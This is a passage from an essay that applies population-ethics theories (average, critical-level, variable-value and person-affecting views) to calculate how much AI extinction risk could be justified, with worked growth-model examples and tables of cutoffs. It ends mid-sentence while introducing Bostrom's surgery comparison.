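Someone could also exploit average utilitarians by deliberately changing the background population. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in another galaxy who create vast numbers of small animals with bland lives and tell us about it, so that average utilitarians here start acting like total utilitarians. A company that wanted permission to deploy a dangerous AI could try something similar by first creating digital minds with a welfare of about zero. If it created enough of them, a regulator who averaged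 over everyone would have to raise the acceptable risk in the rich case from 13% towards 91%, even though the AI would be no safer.

### Adding miserable lives

Averaging can also favour creating people who suffer over creating people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, which Arrhenius (2000) introduced in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears give an example with 10 people at a welfare of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5, so averaging favours adding the person whose life is worse than nothing.

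Suppose AI raises the welfare of 10 billion humans from 6 to 6.9, and one possible system also creates a billion digital minds at −1. The average is then 6.18, which justifies a 2.9% extinction risk. A different system creates 10 billion digital minds at 1 instead. The average falls to 3.95, so a planner using the per-period average would reject this system even if it were perfectly safe. The planner would prefer the system that creates a billion suffering minds, because it adds fewer minds with below-average welfare.

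When the existing average is negative, average utilitarianism can count adding miserable lives as an improvement. Mogensen quotes a case of Parfit's called Hell Three, in which most people have lives much worse than nothing because sadistic tyrants torture them. The tyrants will make any new children suffer slightly less, so having children raises the average, and an average utilitarian has to consider it good. The same could happen in an AI dystopia. If 10 billion minds already had a welfare of −5, creating another 90 billion at −4 would raise the average to −4.1.

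Most philosophers who work on population ethics find it extremely implausible that adding people with terrible lives could be good because it raises the average. Other people are less sure, according to a survey by Mogensen and colleagues. When comparing concrete populations, respondents tended to approve of adding such people if this raised the average. When asked about the principle in the abstract, they mildly disapproved, with an average answer of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). I wouldn't put much weight on the concrete answers, because a higher average looks like an improvement at first sight, and respondents may have reacted to that without thinking about what the additional people would go through.

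If the average welfare of background animals were negative, the problem would extend to our own future. Mogensen points out that average utilitarians might then want humanity to survive even if human lives were, on average, not worth living. If the background average were −1, an AI future with a trillion people at −0.5 would be better than one with 10 billion people at 6, and would justify an 86% risk of extinction. An average of −1 is probably too low for animals with such short lives, but a criterion that could justify this gamble seems badly flawed.

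Average utilitarianism doesn't avoid the paradoxes of additive views, either. Additive views like total utilitarianism lead to either the repugnant conclusion or a strong form of the sadistic conclusion, depending on the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas show that averaging leads to close relatives of both, depending on the background population. Sakamoto (2025), in *Dropping Standard Axioms in Population Economics*, finds rankings that avoid both conclusions by giving up a standard axiom, but ordinary averaging isn't one of them.

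### Per-capita measures in policy

Few philosophers defend average utilitarianism, but policy comparisons between populations usually rely on something like it, as Quiggin pointed out. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears find per-period averages throughout macroeconomics and climate economics, which they attribute partly to tradition and ease of computation. Anyone who uses per-capita consumption to judge a policy that changes the population assumes that additional people don't matter, even though the measure seems neutral.

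Climate economists have started to discuss this assumption openly. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, quote a passage on the question of whether society should promote total or average wellbeing when planning a response to climate change. An assessment of AI that reports only income per person should raise the same question.

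The per-period average is a reasonable shorthand for small changes over a decade or two. Its one advantage for the AI gamble is that a policymaker doesn't have to predict the population for centuries or decide how many digital minds there are, provided the average covers only humans. Jones's baseline figure of 4.9% is a useful estimate of how much extinction risk faster consumption growth alone could justify for a society at American living standards, if extinction is assigned a value of zero.

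But a regulator shouldn't use the per-period average to judge disasters that some people survive. If an AI-designed pandemic killed the poorer half of humanity, average welfare in the earlier example would rise from 5.75 to 6.5. The regulator also needs a separate limit on deaths. The per-life average handles early deaths better and counts the medical benefits of AI, so I prefer it where the data exist, as long as the regulator checks that a policy isn't raising the averages merely by changing when people are born.

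The all-time average is not usable for policy. In the crowded case, an official would accept either no risk of extinction or a 40% risk, depending on whether the calculation includes prehistoric mice.

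## Critical-level views: a higher bar can justify a larger gamble

Critical-level utilitarianism differs from the total view only in the bar, α, that a new life must clear to improve the world. Past lives cancel out under both views, so a critical-level utilitarian doesn't need to know how ancient Egyptians or prehistoric mice lived. Tarsney and Thomas proved that average utilitarianism turns into a view of this kind when the average includes enough animals.

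Blackorby and Donaldson introduced the view in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). In *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert extended it to people with different birth dates and lifespans. They derived it partly from the axiom that the welfare of the dead should not affect present choices.

In the simplest version of the growth model, a bar above zero raises the extinction risk worth taking for abundance, even though it makes extra people less valuable.

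### Raising the bar in the growth model

The simplest version subtracts α from everyone's flow utility in every year. With γ = 2, flow utility then becomes 7 − α − 1/c, so a critical level of 3 has the same effect as lowering Jones's constant ū from 7 to 4:

V = (ū − α)/r − 1/(r + g)

V(no AI) = 4/0.02 − 25 = 175

V(AI) = 4/0.02 − 8.3 = 191.7

δ* = 1 − 175/191.7 = 8.7%

Valuing a year of life at three years of consumption instead of six also gave 8.7%, because the calculation is the same. But we can estimate ū from what people will pay to avoid dying, whereas α is a moral judgement about adding people, which we can't infer from their spending.

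The cutoff keeps rising with the bar:

| Critical level α | AI adds nobody | AI adds 0.5% population growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total view) | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 32% |
| 5 | 18% | 40% |
| 6 | 40% | 57% |
| 6.5 | Any risk is acceptable | Any risk is acceptable |

In the first column, faster growth is worth 16.7 units at every critical level, because the critical level lowers the value of both futures by the same amount. But a higher critical level leaves the planner with less to lose by gambling. At α = 6, it subtracts 300 units, which is 92% of the value of ordinary survival and 88% of the value of abundance. That leaves 25 units without AI and 41.7 with it.

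At α = 6.5, people without AI are below the bar for the first 35 years, until their consumption has doubled, and above it afterward. After discounting, the early shortfall exactly cancels the later surplus. Ordinary survival is then worth no more than extinction, so any chance of abundance is worth taking.

In the static examples, the bar can raise or lower the acceptable risk. At α = 3, doing without AI in the rich case is worth 10 × (6 − 3) = 30 and abundance is worth 100 × (6.9 − 3) = 390, so the cutoff is 92%, slightly above the total view's 91%. In the crowded case, abundance is worth 100 × (1 − 3) = −200, so no risk is acceptable, whereas a total utilitarian would accept up to 40%. Even a fairly low bar rules out the gamble here, because the crowded future is worse than doing without AI once α is above 0.44.

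At α = 3 the crowded future is also worse than extinction, so the planner would prefer an AI that was certain to kill everyone to a perfectly safe one that led to that future. *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (2024) describes a similar problem in a model of a family line, where negative value keeps accumulating if the descendants live below the critical level forever.

### Who has to clear the bar

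These calculations subtract α from every year that anyone lives, including the remaining years of people alive today. But a critical level applies to adding someone to the world, and people alive today have already been added. They will have existed even if the AI kills them tomorrow, so the same critical level is subtracted for them in all three outcomes and cancels out.

In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) takes the benefit of continuing to live to be the difference between how good your whole life will be if you go on living and how good it will be if you die now. Subtracting the same critical level α from the value of both lives doesn't change that difference.

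This correction matters a lot in the baseline. With 1% mortality and a 2% discount rate, two-thirds of the discounted future years belong to people who are already alive. If the critical level applies only to new people, a level of 3 raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 5.7% instead of 8.7%, and a level of 6 raises it to 6.9% instead of 40%. At 6.5 the cutoff is still only 7.1%, because the present population's remaining years count in full.

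It also matters whether the bar applies to each year or to each life. Suppose someone lives for 100 years at a welfare of 6 a year, for a total of 600, and the bar is either 3 a year or 300 a life. Either way, the life contributes 300. If the person lives for 200 years instead, the total is 1,200, and the life contributes 600 under the yearly bar but 900 under the lifetime bar. Blackorby and Donaldson's approach applies the bar once, to lifetime welfare, so the additional years count in full.

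A bar per life therefore treats longer lives differently from additional births, as the per-life average did. The next table applies the bar once to each new person and sets it at the discounted welfare of an average life without AI at α a year. Consumption grows at 10% with AI in every column.

| Critical level α | AI adds nobody | AI halves mortality | AI raises the birth rate from 1% to 1.5% |
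|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 30% | 23% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 30% | 17% |
| 6 | 6.9% | 31% | 13% |

A higher critical level raises the cutoff, the largest extinction risk worth taking, when it reduces the value of ordinary survival by a larger proportion than the value of abundance. When AI brings many additional births, a higher critical level reduces the value of abundance by a larger proportion, so the cutoff falls.

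The rich case changes direction for the same reason. The bar applies only to the 90 billion people who aren't among the 10 billion alive at the decision. At α = 3, abundance is worth 69 + 351 = 420 and doing without AI is worth 60, so the cutoff is 86% instead of 92%. At α = 6, the cutoff is 60%. In the crowded case, no risk is acceptable at either level, as before.

New people matter more to a planner who discounts less, and Blackorby and colleagues conclude that their framework rules out social discounting. If the planner discounts only for a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, new people account for 83% of the future, and increasing α from 0 to 6 raises the baseline cutoff from 1% to 3.6%. The cutoff more than triples, but it remains far below the 40% that comes from applying the bar to everyone.

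### Futures that nobody can rank

With a single critical level, adding a person makes no difference at exactly one level of welfare. Broome has described a contrary intuition, which Bossert and colleagues discuss, that adding a person is neutral over a range of levels. Critical-range views replace α with an interval. One future is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the interval. If the ranking depends on which level is used, neither future is better, and they aren't equally good either.

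*What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) derives a rule for gambles that compares expected values at each critical level separately. Under this rule, the AI gamble has two cutoffs. If the critical levels range from 0 to 5 and the AI raises the birth rate, deployment is better when the extinction risk is below 17% and worse when it is above 29%. Between those cutoffs, the view doesn't rank the options.

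In the crowded case, a critical level of 0 gives an extinction-risk cutoff of 40%, but a level of 5 makes abundance worse than doing without AI. Deployment is therefore worse at any risk above 40%, and the options are unranked at any lower risk, including zero.

A wider range leaves more gambles unranked. If it included every possible welfare level, we could never rank two options with different expected numbers of people. Any change in the extinction risk changes that number, so we could not use such a view to decide how much risk is worth taking.

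Even a moderate range of critical levels can stop a clear loss from making an outcome worse. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (Thornley 2022) develops Broome's objection that neutral lives can "swallow up" good and bad. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4, and a perfectly safe AI lowers the welfare of the 10 billion people alive from 6 to 1 while adding 30 billion people at 2. The existing people lose 50 billion units in total. The new people add 60 billion at a critical level of 0 and subtract 60 billion at a level of 4. Because the gain at level 0 exceeds the loss, the AI is not worse than doing without it, even though everyone alive loses most of their welfare and the only compensation is lives that are supposed to be neutral.

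Thornley explains that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson extends the range to moments within a life. Adding a moderately good year to someone's life can then make that life neither better nor worse, so even some of AI's medical benefits might not count as improvements.

Lederman and colleagues also argue against having any range at all. Their example compares two gambles involving Ann, Bob and Carol, who would all have the same welfare, somewhere inside the range. The first gives even odds that all three exist or that only Ann does. The second gives even odds that Ann and Bob exist or that Ann and Carol do. Each person has the same chance of existing and the same welfare under both gambles, so the gambles seem equally good. If Bob is made slightly better off in the first, it becomes the better gamble.

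But a critical-range view can't rank three such people against two, or one against two. The first gamble would be better even though none of its outcomes was at least as good as any outcome of the second. Lederman and colleagues propose an axiom, Negative Dominance, that forbids this, and show that a critical-range view can satisfy it only if the range is a single level. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses the same axiom to rule out any view on which adding a person with a certain kind of life makes two outcomes incomparable.

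One possible answer is that comparisons between outcomes are more basic than comparisons between gambles, so we shouldn't draw conclusions about outcomes from comparisons between gambles. That may be right, but someone who gives this answer has less reason to trust what the view implies about gambles, and a society deciding about AI needs guidance on gambles.

### A margin instead of a range

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, keep a single critical level, α, but require one future to beat the other by a margin. The margin can depend on the difference in population size. If it is proportional to that difference, say 3 units per person, the result is the same as a critical range from α − 3 to α + 3.

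Their new proposal is a constant margin, H. If we add k people at the same level of welfare, the change is unranked when that level lies between

α − H/k and α + H/k

With α at 3 and H at 10, adding one person is unranked if their welfare is anywhere from −7 to 13. For a hundred people the range is 2.9 to 3.1 per person, and for the 90 billion in our examples it is negligible. A constant margin of this size therefore gives nearly the same answers about AI abundance as a single critical level.

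A margin of 30 billion units would be large enough to matter. But with a margin that large, we could never say that adding one person made the world worse, however terrible their life. It is hard to see how one constant could work for evaluating both a single birth and the future of humanity.

Constant margins are also hard to extend to gambles. The axioms in Lederman and colleagues' paper imply that multiplying both populations by the same number never changes how they rank. A constant margin violates this, because a difference too small to count between two villages could count between a million copies of each. A planner who used such a margin for the AI gamble would have to reject at least one of those axioms.

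### What a positive bar costs

The main reason for a positive critical level is to avoid the repugnant conclusion. *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) recommends one for this reason. At α = 3, no number of people at a welfare of 0.1 can make up for the loss of 10 billion people at 6, because each person at 0.1 subtracts 2.9 from the value of the world.

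A large enough population at 3.01 would still be better than any number of wonderful lives. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) suggests that this may not seem very repugnant if the critical level is high enough, but calls a high level "a double-edged sword".

Like averaging, critical-level views imply the sadistic conclusion. Suppose one AI system would create a billion digital minds at a welfare of −10, and another would create 10 billion at 1. With α at 3, the suffering minds reduce the value of the world by 13 billion units and the mildly happy ones reduce it by 20 billion, so the planner should prefer the system that creates the suffering minds.

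Thornley adds that a tiny difference in welfare can greatly change how populations rank. Two lives might differ only by a sweet and a sore finger and still fall on opposite sides of the bar. A large enough population of the slightly better lives is then better than any population of wonderful lives, and a large enough population of the slightly worse lives is worse than any population of awful lives.

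Digital minds could make this a practical problem. Suppose AI raises the welfare of the 10 billion people alive from 6 to 6.9 and also creates 10 trillion minds with a welfare of 3.01 each. At α = 3, the acceptable risk is 64%. If the minds' welfare is 2.99 instead, abundance is worse than extinction and no risk is acceptable. The result changes with a difference of 0.02 in welfare, and nobody can measure the welfare of a digital mind.

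A critical range avoids both conclusions if it includes zero and extends above it, for instance from 0 to 6. Bossert and colleagues show that, on such a view, adding a happy person also never makes things worse. This works because the view leaves many comparisons undecided, including the crowded case at low risk.

The published condition would also allow a constant margin with α at zero, but this appears to be a mistake. However large the margin, the total welfare of enough people at 0.1 will exceed that of 10 billion people at 6 by more than the margin, so the repugnant conclusion still follows.

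### Where to set the bar

Bossert and colleagues' paper on critical sets recounts an older objection from Broome, that a single critical level is difficult to identify and justify. Zero marks a boundary that matters to the person living the life, but a level of 3 doesn't, because lives slightly below and slightly above it are both well worth living.

With γ = 2, a critical level of 3 corresponds to consumption of about $10,000 a year, 5 to $20,000, and 6 to the American average of $40,000. Most people today live on less than $10,000, so a planner who set the critical level at 3 would have to say that their births made the world worse, apart from any effects on others. With log utility, the same level corresponds to only about $2,000 a year, so the choice of α also depends on a welfare formula that is unreliable at low incomes.

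We could instead choose α by deciding how large a population should be. When a planner can share a fixed resource among any number of people, a higher critical level makes the best population smaller. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson think it natural to allow the best population to be zero if the resource is very scarce. Under the total view, the best population was 35 billion when γ = 2 and the resource could give 10 billion people American living standards. The next table adds higher critical levels.

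| Critical level α | Best population | Consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 billion | $11,400 |
| 3 | 20 billion | $20,000 |
| 5 | 10 billion | $40,000 |
| 6 | 5 billion | $80,000 |

Someone who thinks 10 billion people at American living standards is about the right population has in effect chosen a critical level of 5. Describing the level this way makes it easier to discuss, but it is circular, because the level was supposed to determine the best population. People who disagree about the best population will also disagree about the level.

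### Using a critical level in policy

A government couldn't easily defend any particular α to its citizens, so it shouldn't base a risk limit on one. It could still vary α to test how far a proposal depends on adding people. At the baseline discount rate, α makes little difference if AI only makes people richer (the cutoff stays between 4.9% and 7.1% for any α from 0 to 6.5) or if AI halves mortality and births continue at the same rate (the cutoff stays near 30%). But if the benefits come from a higher birth rate, the cutoff drops from 29% to 13% as α rises to 6, so a regulator should be much more sceptical of a proposal that is acceptable only at the higher cutoff.

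The regulator would have to check that the analysis applies the bar only to new people. Subtracting it from everyone's welfare turns a doubt about the value of creating people into a reason to accept a 40% risk of killing people who are already alive.

A critical range better reflects our uncertainty over α, but it leaves open what an official should do when the risk falls between the two cutoffs. The official would need a further rule, such as deploying the AI only if doing so is better at every level in the range. Under that rule, the official would reject even a perfectly safe AI in the crowded case.

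## Variable-value views: extra people count for less as numbers grow

On a critical-level view, a new person needs the same welfare to add value whether the world already holds a thousand people or a trillion. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started instead from the intuition that adding people matters more when there are few than when there are many. As Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, summarises the argument, we go to great trouble to save the last members of an endangered species because so few are left, and perhaps the same holds for people.

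The resulting criterion is the earlier variable-value formula, with the function g written as f from here on:

V = f(N) × w

Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, analysed a variable-value view but did not recommend it for impartial comparisons between futures. Ng found the repugnant conclusion compelling and preferred the total view.

### How fast the weight flattens

One convenient choice of f is

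f(N) = K × (1 − e^(−N/K))

K determines what counts as a large population, since f(N) is close to N when N is well below K and close to K when N is well above it. If K is 10 billion, the ten-billionth person at the average level of welfare counts 37% as much as the first, and the hundred-billionth counts less than 0.01% as much.

At that K, the future without AI is worth 6.32 × 6 = 37.9. The rich case is worth 10 × 6.9 = 69, so the acceptable extinction risk is 45%. The crowded case is worth only 10 × 1 = 10, which is less than doing without AI, so no risk is acceptable. Other values of K give anything between the average and total results:

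| K | Rich case | Crowded case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 13% | No risk is acceptable |
| 10 billion | 45% | No risk is acceptable |
| 100 billion | 87% | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 91% | 37% |
| No limit (total view) | 91% | 40% |

The crowded future becomes better than the future without AI once K passes about 78 billion. Nothing about the AI changes at that point.

A ceiling on f rules out some of the extreme risks that the total view allows. With K at 10 billion and welfare limited to 7, no future can be worth more than 70, so a society that starts at 37.9 should never accept a risk above 46%, however many people the AI might add. The same limit applies to the combined risk of a series of gambles. The society takes each gamble only if the chance of survival times the value of success is at least its current value, so its overall chance of survival can't fall below 37.9/70, or about 54%.

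Variable-value views also give little weight to tiny chances of vast populations. A one-in-a-billion chance of adding 10²⁰ people justifies a 91% extinction risk on the total view, but a risk of less than one in a billion on the variable-value view.

### An exponent instead of a ceiling

The number weight ν, which Growiec and Prettner use, replaces f(N) with N^ν. If the population grows at rate n, N^ν grows at rate νn, so the effective discount rate is

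r = ρ − νn

In the baseline model, suppose AI adds half a percentage point of population growth and the population would otherwise be constant. With ν at 0.5, r is 1.75% with AI and 2% without it:

V(AI) = 7/0.0175 − 1/(0.0175 + 0.10) = 391.5

δ* = 1 − 325/391.5 = 17%

The cutoff is 4.9% when ν is 0 and 29% when ν is 1.

Growiec and Prettner note that readers can interpret the discount rate in their tables as ρ − νn. But they use the same rate with and without AI, so this covers only population growth that would happen either way. If AI raises population growth, the rate should be lower in the future with AI. With 30% consumption growth, a curvature of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, their published cutoff is 0.28%. If AI adds half a percentage point to population growth and people count in full, the rate with AI falls to 2.5% and the cutoff rises to 17%. With ν at 0.5, the cutoff is 8.6%. Their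 planner's refusal to accept almost any risk therefore also depends on the assumption that AI does not add people.

An exponent makes numbers count for less but sets no limit on what they can add up to. The difference becomes large if the population keeps growing:

| Population growth with AI | Total view | ν = 0.5 | f with K = 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29% | 17% | 16% |
| 1% | 53% | 29% | 23% |
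| 2% | 100% | 53% | 30% |
| 4% | 100% | 100% | 34% |

The values in the last column are for a starting population of 10 billion, with f applied to the number of people alive at each time. They can never exceed 40% at this rate of consumption growth. With ν at 0.5, the future still becomes infinitely valuable, but at 4% growth instead of 2%.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, recall the corresponding result that multiplying average welfare by f avoids the repugnant conclusion only if f has an upper limit. With ν at 0.5, a population of more than 36 trillion at a welfare of 0.1 is better than one of 10 billion at 6. The threshold on the total view is 600 billion, so the exponent makes the required population 60 times larger but does not avoid the repugnant conclusion. Using the logarithm of N as f does not avoid it either, because the logarithm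 also has no upper limit.

### Valuing people less is not the same as avoiding risk

harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, noticed that Jones's planner would take nearly suicidal risks if AI raised population growth enough, and that repeating such decisions would ensure ruin. harsimony proposed making the planner more risk-averse at the level of the whole population, using the natural logarithm. The inspiration was the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

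The formula takes the logarithm of the number of people at each date and multiplies it by flow utility, so it is a variable-value view in which f(N) is log N. The planner remains risk-neutral about the result. A Kelly bettor never risks everything because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but harsimony gives extinction a value of zero, which removes that protection. A planner who maximised the expected logarithm of total welfare, which this formula does not do, would accept no extinction risk at all.

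The derivation also has problems. harsimony sets the starting population to 1 because shifting a utility function supposedly makes no difference. The shift matters here because log N multiplies flow utility while the value of extinction stays fixed at zero. In the baseline with half a percentage point of AI-era population growth and 10 billion people at the start, the cutoff is 5.9% if we count individual people, 14% if we count in billions, and 100% if we count in units of 10 billion. In the last case, log N is zero without AI, so the formula gives an ordinary human future no value.

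The reported numbers don't all follow from the formulas, either. If population growth rises from 1% to 2%, harsimony gives acceptable risks of 52% without any dampening and 36% with the logarithm. The 36% conflicts with the printed formula, which sets the minimum chance of survival at one half times a factor below one, so the acceptable risk has to be above 50%. A third version, with a more sharply curved function, gives 8%. harsimony observes that this figure barely changes with population growth when the starting population is today's, so this version is in effect the per-period average.

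So harsimony's figures are not reliable evidence about aversion to risk, but the proposal is worth working out properly. The next table compares two planners on the static examples. One multiplies average welfare by the square root of population (ν = 0.5). The other maximises the expected square root of total welfare.

| Change that AI brings for 10 billion people at a welfare of 6 | Total view, risk-neutral | Square root of population × average welfare | Square root of total welfare |
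|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many people, still at 6 | 90% | 68% | 68% |
| The same people at 6.9 | 13% | 13% | 7% |
| Rich case | 91% | 73% | 71% |
| Crowded case | 40% | No risk is acceptable | 23% |

The two planners agree when AI changes only the number of people. They differ when it changes how well people live, because the risk-averse planner is also cautious about gambling for higher welfare. They disagree most about the crowded case. Risk aversion never changes the ranking of two certain outcomes, so the risk-averse planner would still choose the crowded future if it were certain to be safe, while the variable-value planner would reject it. Someone who dislikes the total view only because it gambles too much should therefore add risk aversion to it, but anyone who dislikes the crowded future itself has to change how much extra people count.

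One difficulty with risk aversion about total welfare is that the total includes past welfare, so the past affects how much risk is acceptable. If 100 billion past people had an average welfare of 1, the total is 100 with extinction, 160 without AI and 790 in the rich case. The square-root planner's cutoff in the rich case then rises from 71% to 85%. If past welfare is large enough, the planner is nearly risk-neutral about future welfare.

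Growiec and Prettner suggest that people might be especially averse to extinction because having children hedges against one's own death but not against the death of everyone. They also cite work arguing that evolution should make us more averse to shared risks than to equivalent individual ones. They suggest that a higher discount rate can represent any such extra aversion. That may work for a danger that continues year after year, but not for a one-off gamble in Jones's baseline, where doubling the discount rate to 4% raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 5.7%. The aversion has to be included in the value of the outcomes, as in the square-root example.

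### The bar that new people have to clear

On a variable-value view, a new person adds to the population but may also lower its average welfare. For an additional person to improve the world, their welfare must exceed

w × [1 − N × f′(N) / f(N)]

where w is the existing average and f′(N) is the slope of f. With K at 10 billion, the bar is 2.5 in a world of 10 billion people at 6. In the rich future it is 6.897, so adding someone who lives as well as an average American does today would make that future worse, even if nobody else noticed.

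Few people would accept that, and Spears and Stefánsson (2024) build an argument on this in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*. They ask us to suppose that the future is vast and that most people in it live much better than we do. Even then, the existence of one happy present-day professor surely doesn't make the world worse. To respect that judgement, f has to flatten very slowly. In the rich case, K must be at least 31 billion for adding an average American not to make the world worse, and the acceptable extinction risk is then 75% instead of 45%.

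In Spears and Stefánsson's example, K has to be at least 2.35 trillion. With that K, 1.3 trillion people at 1% of an excellent life's welfare are better on this view than 10 billion people with excellent lives. On the total view, the larger population is better once it exceeds a trillion. With the same K, the variable-value view justifies risks of 91% and 39% in our two cases, almost exactly the total view's answers. Spears and Stefánsson compare their result to the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem about money, which shows that anyone who always turns down slightly favourable small bets must also turn down absurdly favourable large ones. In both results, a reasonable-looking curve can't fit our judgements about small changes and large ones together.

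They acknowledge that one way out is to limit how much any one person's welfare can contribute. Jones's utility function with γ = 2 already has such a limit, at 7. But this helps only a little, because K would still have to grow with the population. Even if everyone else had a welfare of 7, K would have to be about a third of the whole population to keep an extra person with the welfare of an average American from lowering the population's value.

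If past people count, f can be almost at its ceiling before the gamble begins. With 100 billion past humans at a welfare of 1 and K at 10 billion, f is already flat, so the view coincides with the all-time average and the rich-case cutoff rises from 45% to 85%. Tarsney and Thomas prove that a large enough background population turns variable-value views into critical-level views, as it does with averaging views. The philosopher James Hudson objected in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987) that variable-value views are no improvement on the theories they combine. His example, as Sider retells it, applies the Egyptology objection to creating a happy hermit who never meets anyone.

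### Bad lives should not count for less

This view also implies the sadistic conclusion. With K at 10 billion, the planner, like the average utilitarian earlier, prefers a billion suffering digital minds to 10 billion mildly happy ones. Bossert and colleagues prove a general result for a large family of views, including ones that combine a flattening f with a critical level. Any view in the family that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one, provided that a fixed group of people makes less and less difference as an equally well-off population around it grows.

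As f flattens, additional miserable lives also count for less. If K is 10 billion, a dystopia with 100 billion people at −5 has a value of −50, and one with 100 trillion has nearly the same value. A planner would see almost no reason to prevent the larger dystopia from replacing the smaller one. Parfit argued that we should never discount an additional life of suffering in this way, and it is hard to disagree.

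We could apply f only to good lives and count bad lives in full, but this creates a new problem for large populations. Suppose one life in a thousand has a welfare of −10 and the rest have 6. The good lives can never contribute more than 60, while the total from the bad lives grows in proportion to the population. Even though 999 people in every thousand live well, on this view the future is worse than extinction once there are more than about 6 trillion people.

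### Geometrism

Sider showed that a compromise between the total and average views doesn't have to penalise the creation of happy people. Sider's example, geometrism, lines people up from the highest welfare to the lowest and gives each a slightly smaller weight than the person before:

V = u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …

Here r is a number just above 1, not a discount rate. People with negative welfare form a second line, starting with the worst-off, and the two sums are added. A new happy person joins the first line and moves everyone below them back one place, but the total always rises. When everyone is equally well off, the weights add up to almost the same f as before, so geometrism gives the same cutoffs in our examples, 45% and no acceptable risk.

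The drawback is that geometrism gives the most weight to the best-off people. With K at 10 billion, it prefers a world where 5 billion people have a welfare of 7 and 5 billion have 4.5 to a world where all 10 billion have 6. The first world is more unequal and has a lower average, yet a planner who followed geometrism would accept a 0.9% risk of extinction to reach it. Sider did not endorse the theory, partly because of such results. The number of Egyptians also matters again if there are two hermits, because the Egyptians ranked between them affect how much one hermit's welfare counts against the other's.

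Starting the line with the worst-off person fixes the inequality but brings back the objection to adding happy people. Tarsney and Thomas find that, when the background population is large, this version can imply that adding one person whose life is slightly worse than the best existing lives is so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it. They call this the Snobbish Conclusion.

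### Choosing f for a real decision

A regulator who adopted a variable-value view would have to choose the shape of f and how fast it flattens, with little evidence for either. We could try to infer both from a judgement about the best population, as with the critical level. Suppose a fixed resource that can support 10 billion people at American living standards should support exactly that many. With γ = 2, this implies a ν of 1/6 if f is a power of N, and a K of 3.4 billion if f has a ceiling. Both versions give the same best population, but in the rich case the power version implies an acceptable risk of 41% and the ceiling version 18%.

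The cutoffs are much closer when AI changes the population slowly. With half a point of extra population growth in the baseline, they are 8.9% and 7.3%. The choice of f therefore matters less for the moderate demographic effects a government might forecast than for a tenfold jump in population.

This makes the number weight a useful test of a proposal, even if nobody can defend a particular value for it. In the same baseline, deploying an AI with a 10% extinction risk is worthwhile only if ν is at least about 0.2, and one with a 17% risk only if ν is at least 0.5. Officials could publish this threshold so the public can see how much weight on additional people the proposal requires. They should count suffering separately and in full, because a weight that discounts additional happy people would also discount additional miserable ones.

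## Counting only people already alive

Variable-value views give extra people less weight as their number grows. The simplest person-affecting view gives them no weight, so neither the 90 billion people whom AI might add nor the future generations lost to extinction affect whether the risk is worth taking.

This view counts only the welfare of the 10 billion people alive at the time of the decision, so the static examples give the same cutoffs as the per-period average. The highest acceptable extinction risk is 13% in the rich case, and no risk is acceptable in the crowded case.

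The baseline growth model needs a small change. Each year 1% of the people who count will die, and nobody who counts replaces them, so the effective discount rate is 3% instead of 2%:

V(no AI) = 7/0.03 − 1/(0.03 + 0.02) = 213.3

V(AI) = 7/0.03 − 1/(0.03 + 0.10) = 225.6

δ* = 1 − 213.3/225.6 = 5.5%

| What AI does, besides raising consumption growth to 10% | Total view | Only people alive today |
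|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| Raises the birth rate from 1% to 1.5% | 29% | 5.5% |
| Prevents a 0.5% yearly decline caused by low births | 25% | 5.5% |
| Halves mortality | 29% | 22% |

Ignoring future people hardly changes the first row because they would gain from the AI in nearly the same proportion as people alive today. In the other rows, births no longer count, but longer lives still justify a large risk.

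### Happy and miserable lives

Most of us think a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but has a strong reason not to have one who would suffer terribly. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. On a person-affecting view that includes the asymmetry, additional miserable lives count in full, but additional happy lives don't count at all.

Suppose AI leads to the rich case but also creates a billion digital minds with a welfare of −10 each. The total welfare of people alive today is 69, measured in billions of people times welfare, and the suffering minds subtract 10. That leaves 59, less than the 60 without AI, so no extinction risk is acceptable. Adding a trillion happy minds would not change this, because their happiness doesn't count toward the total.

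The asymmetry can also make extinction seem preferable. If one future person in a thousand has a welfare of −10, their combined suffering outweighs the welfare of everyone alive today once more than 6 trillion people are still to be born, which would take 60,000 years at 100 million births a year. Without the asymmetry, though, the view would ignore the suffering of any minds we create.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

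Bostrom applies a person-affecting view to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The patient may die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation. Everyone alive today will also die, most within decades, unless medicine improves enormously.

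The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. This gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching increases expected years of life if

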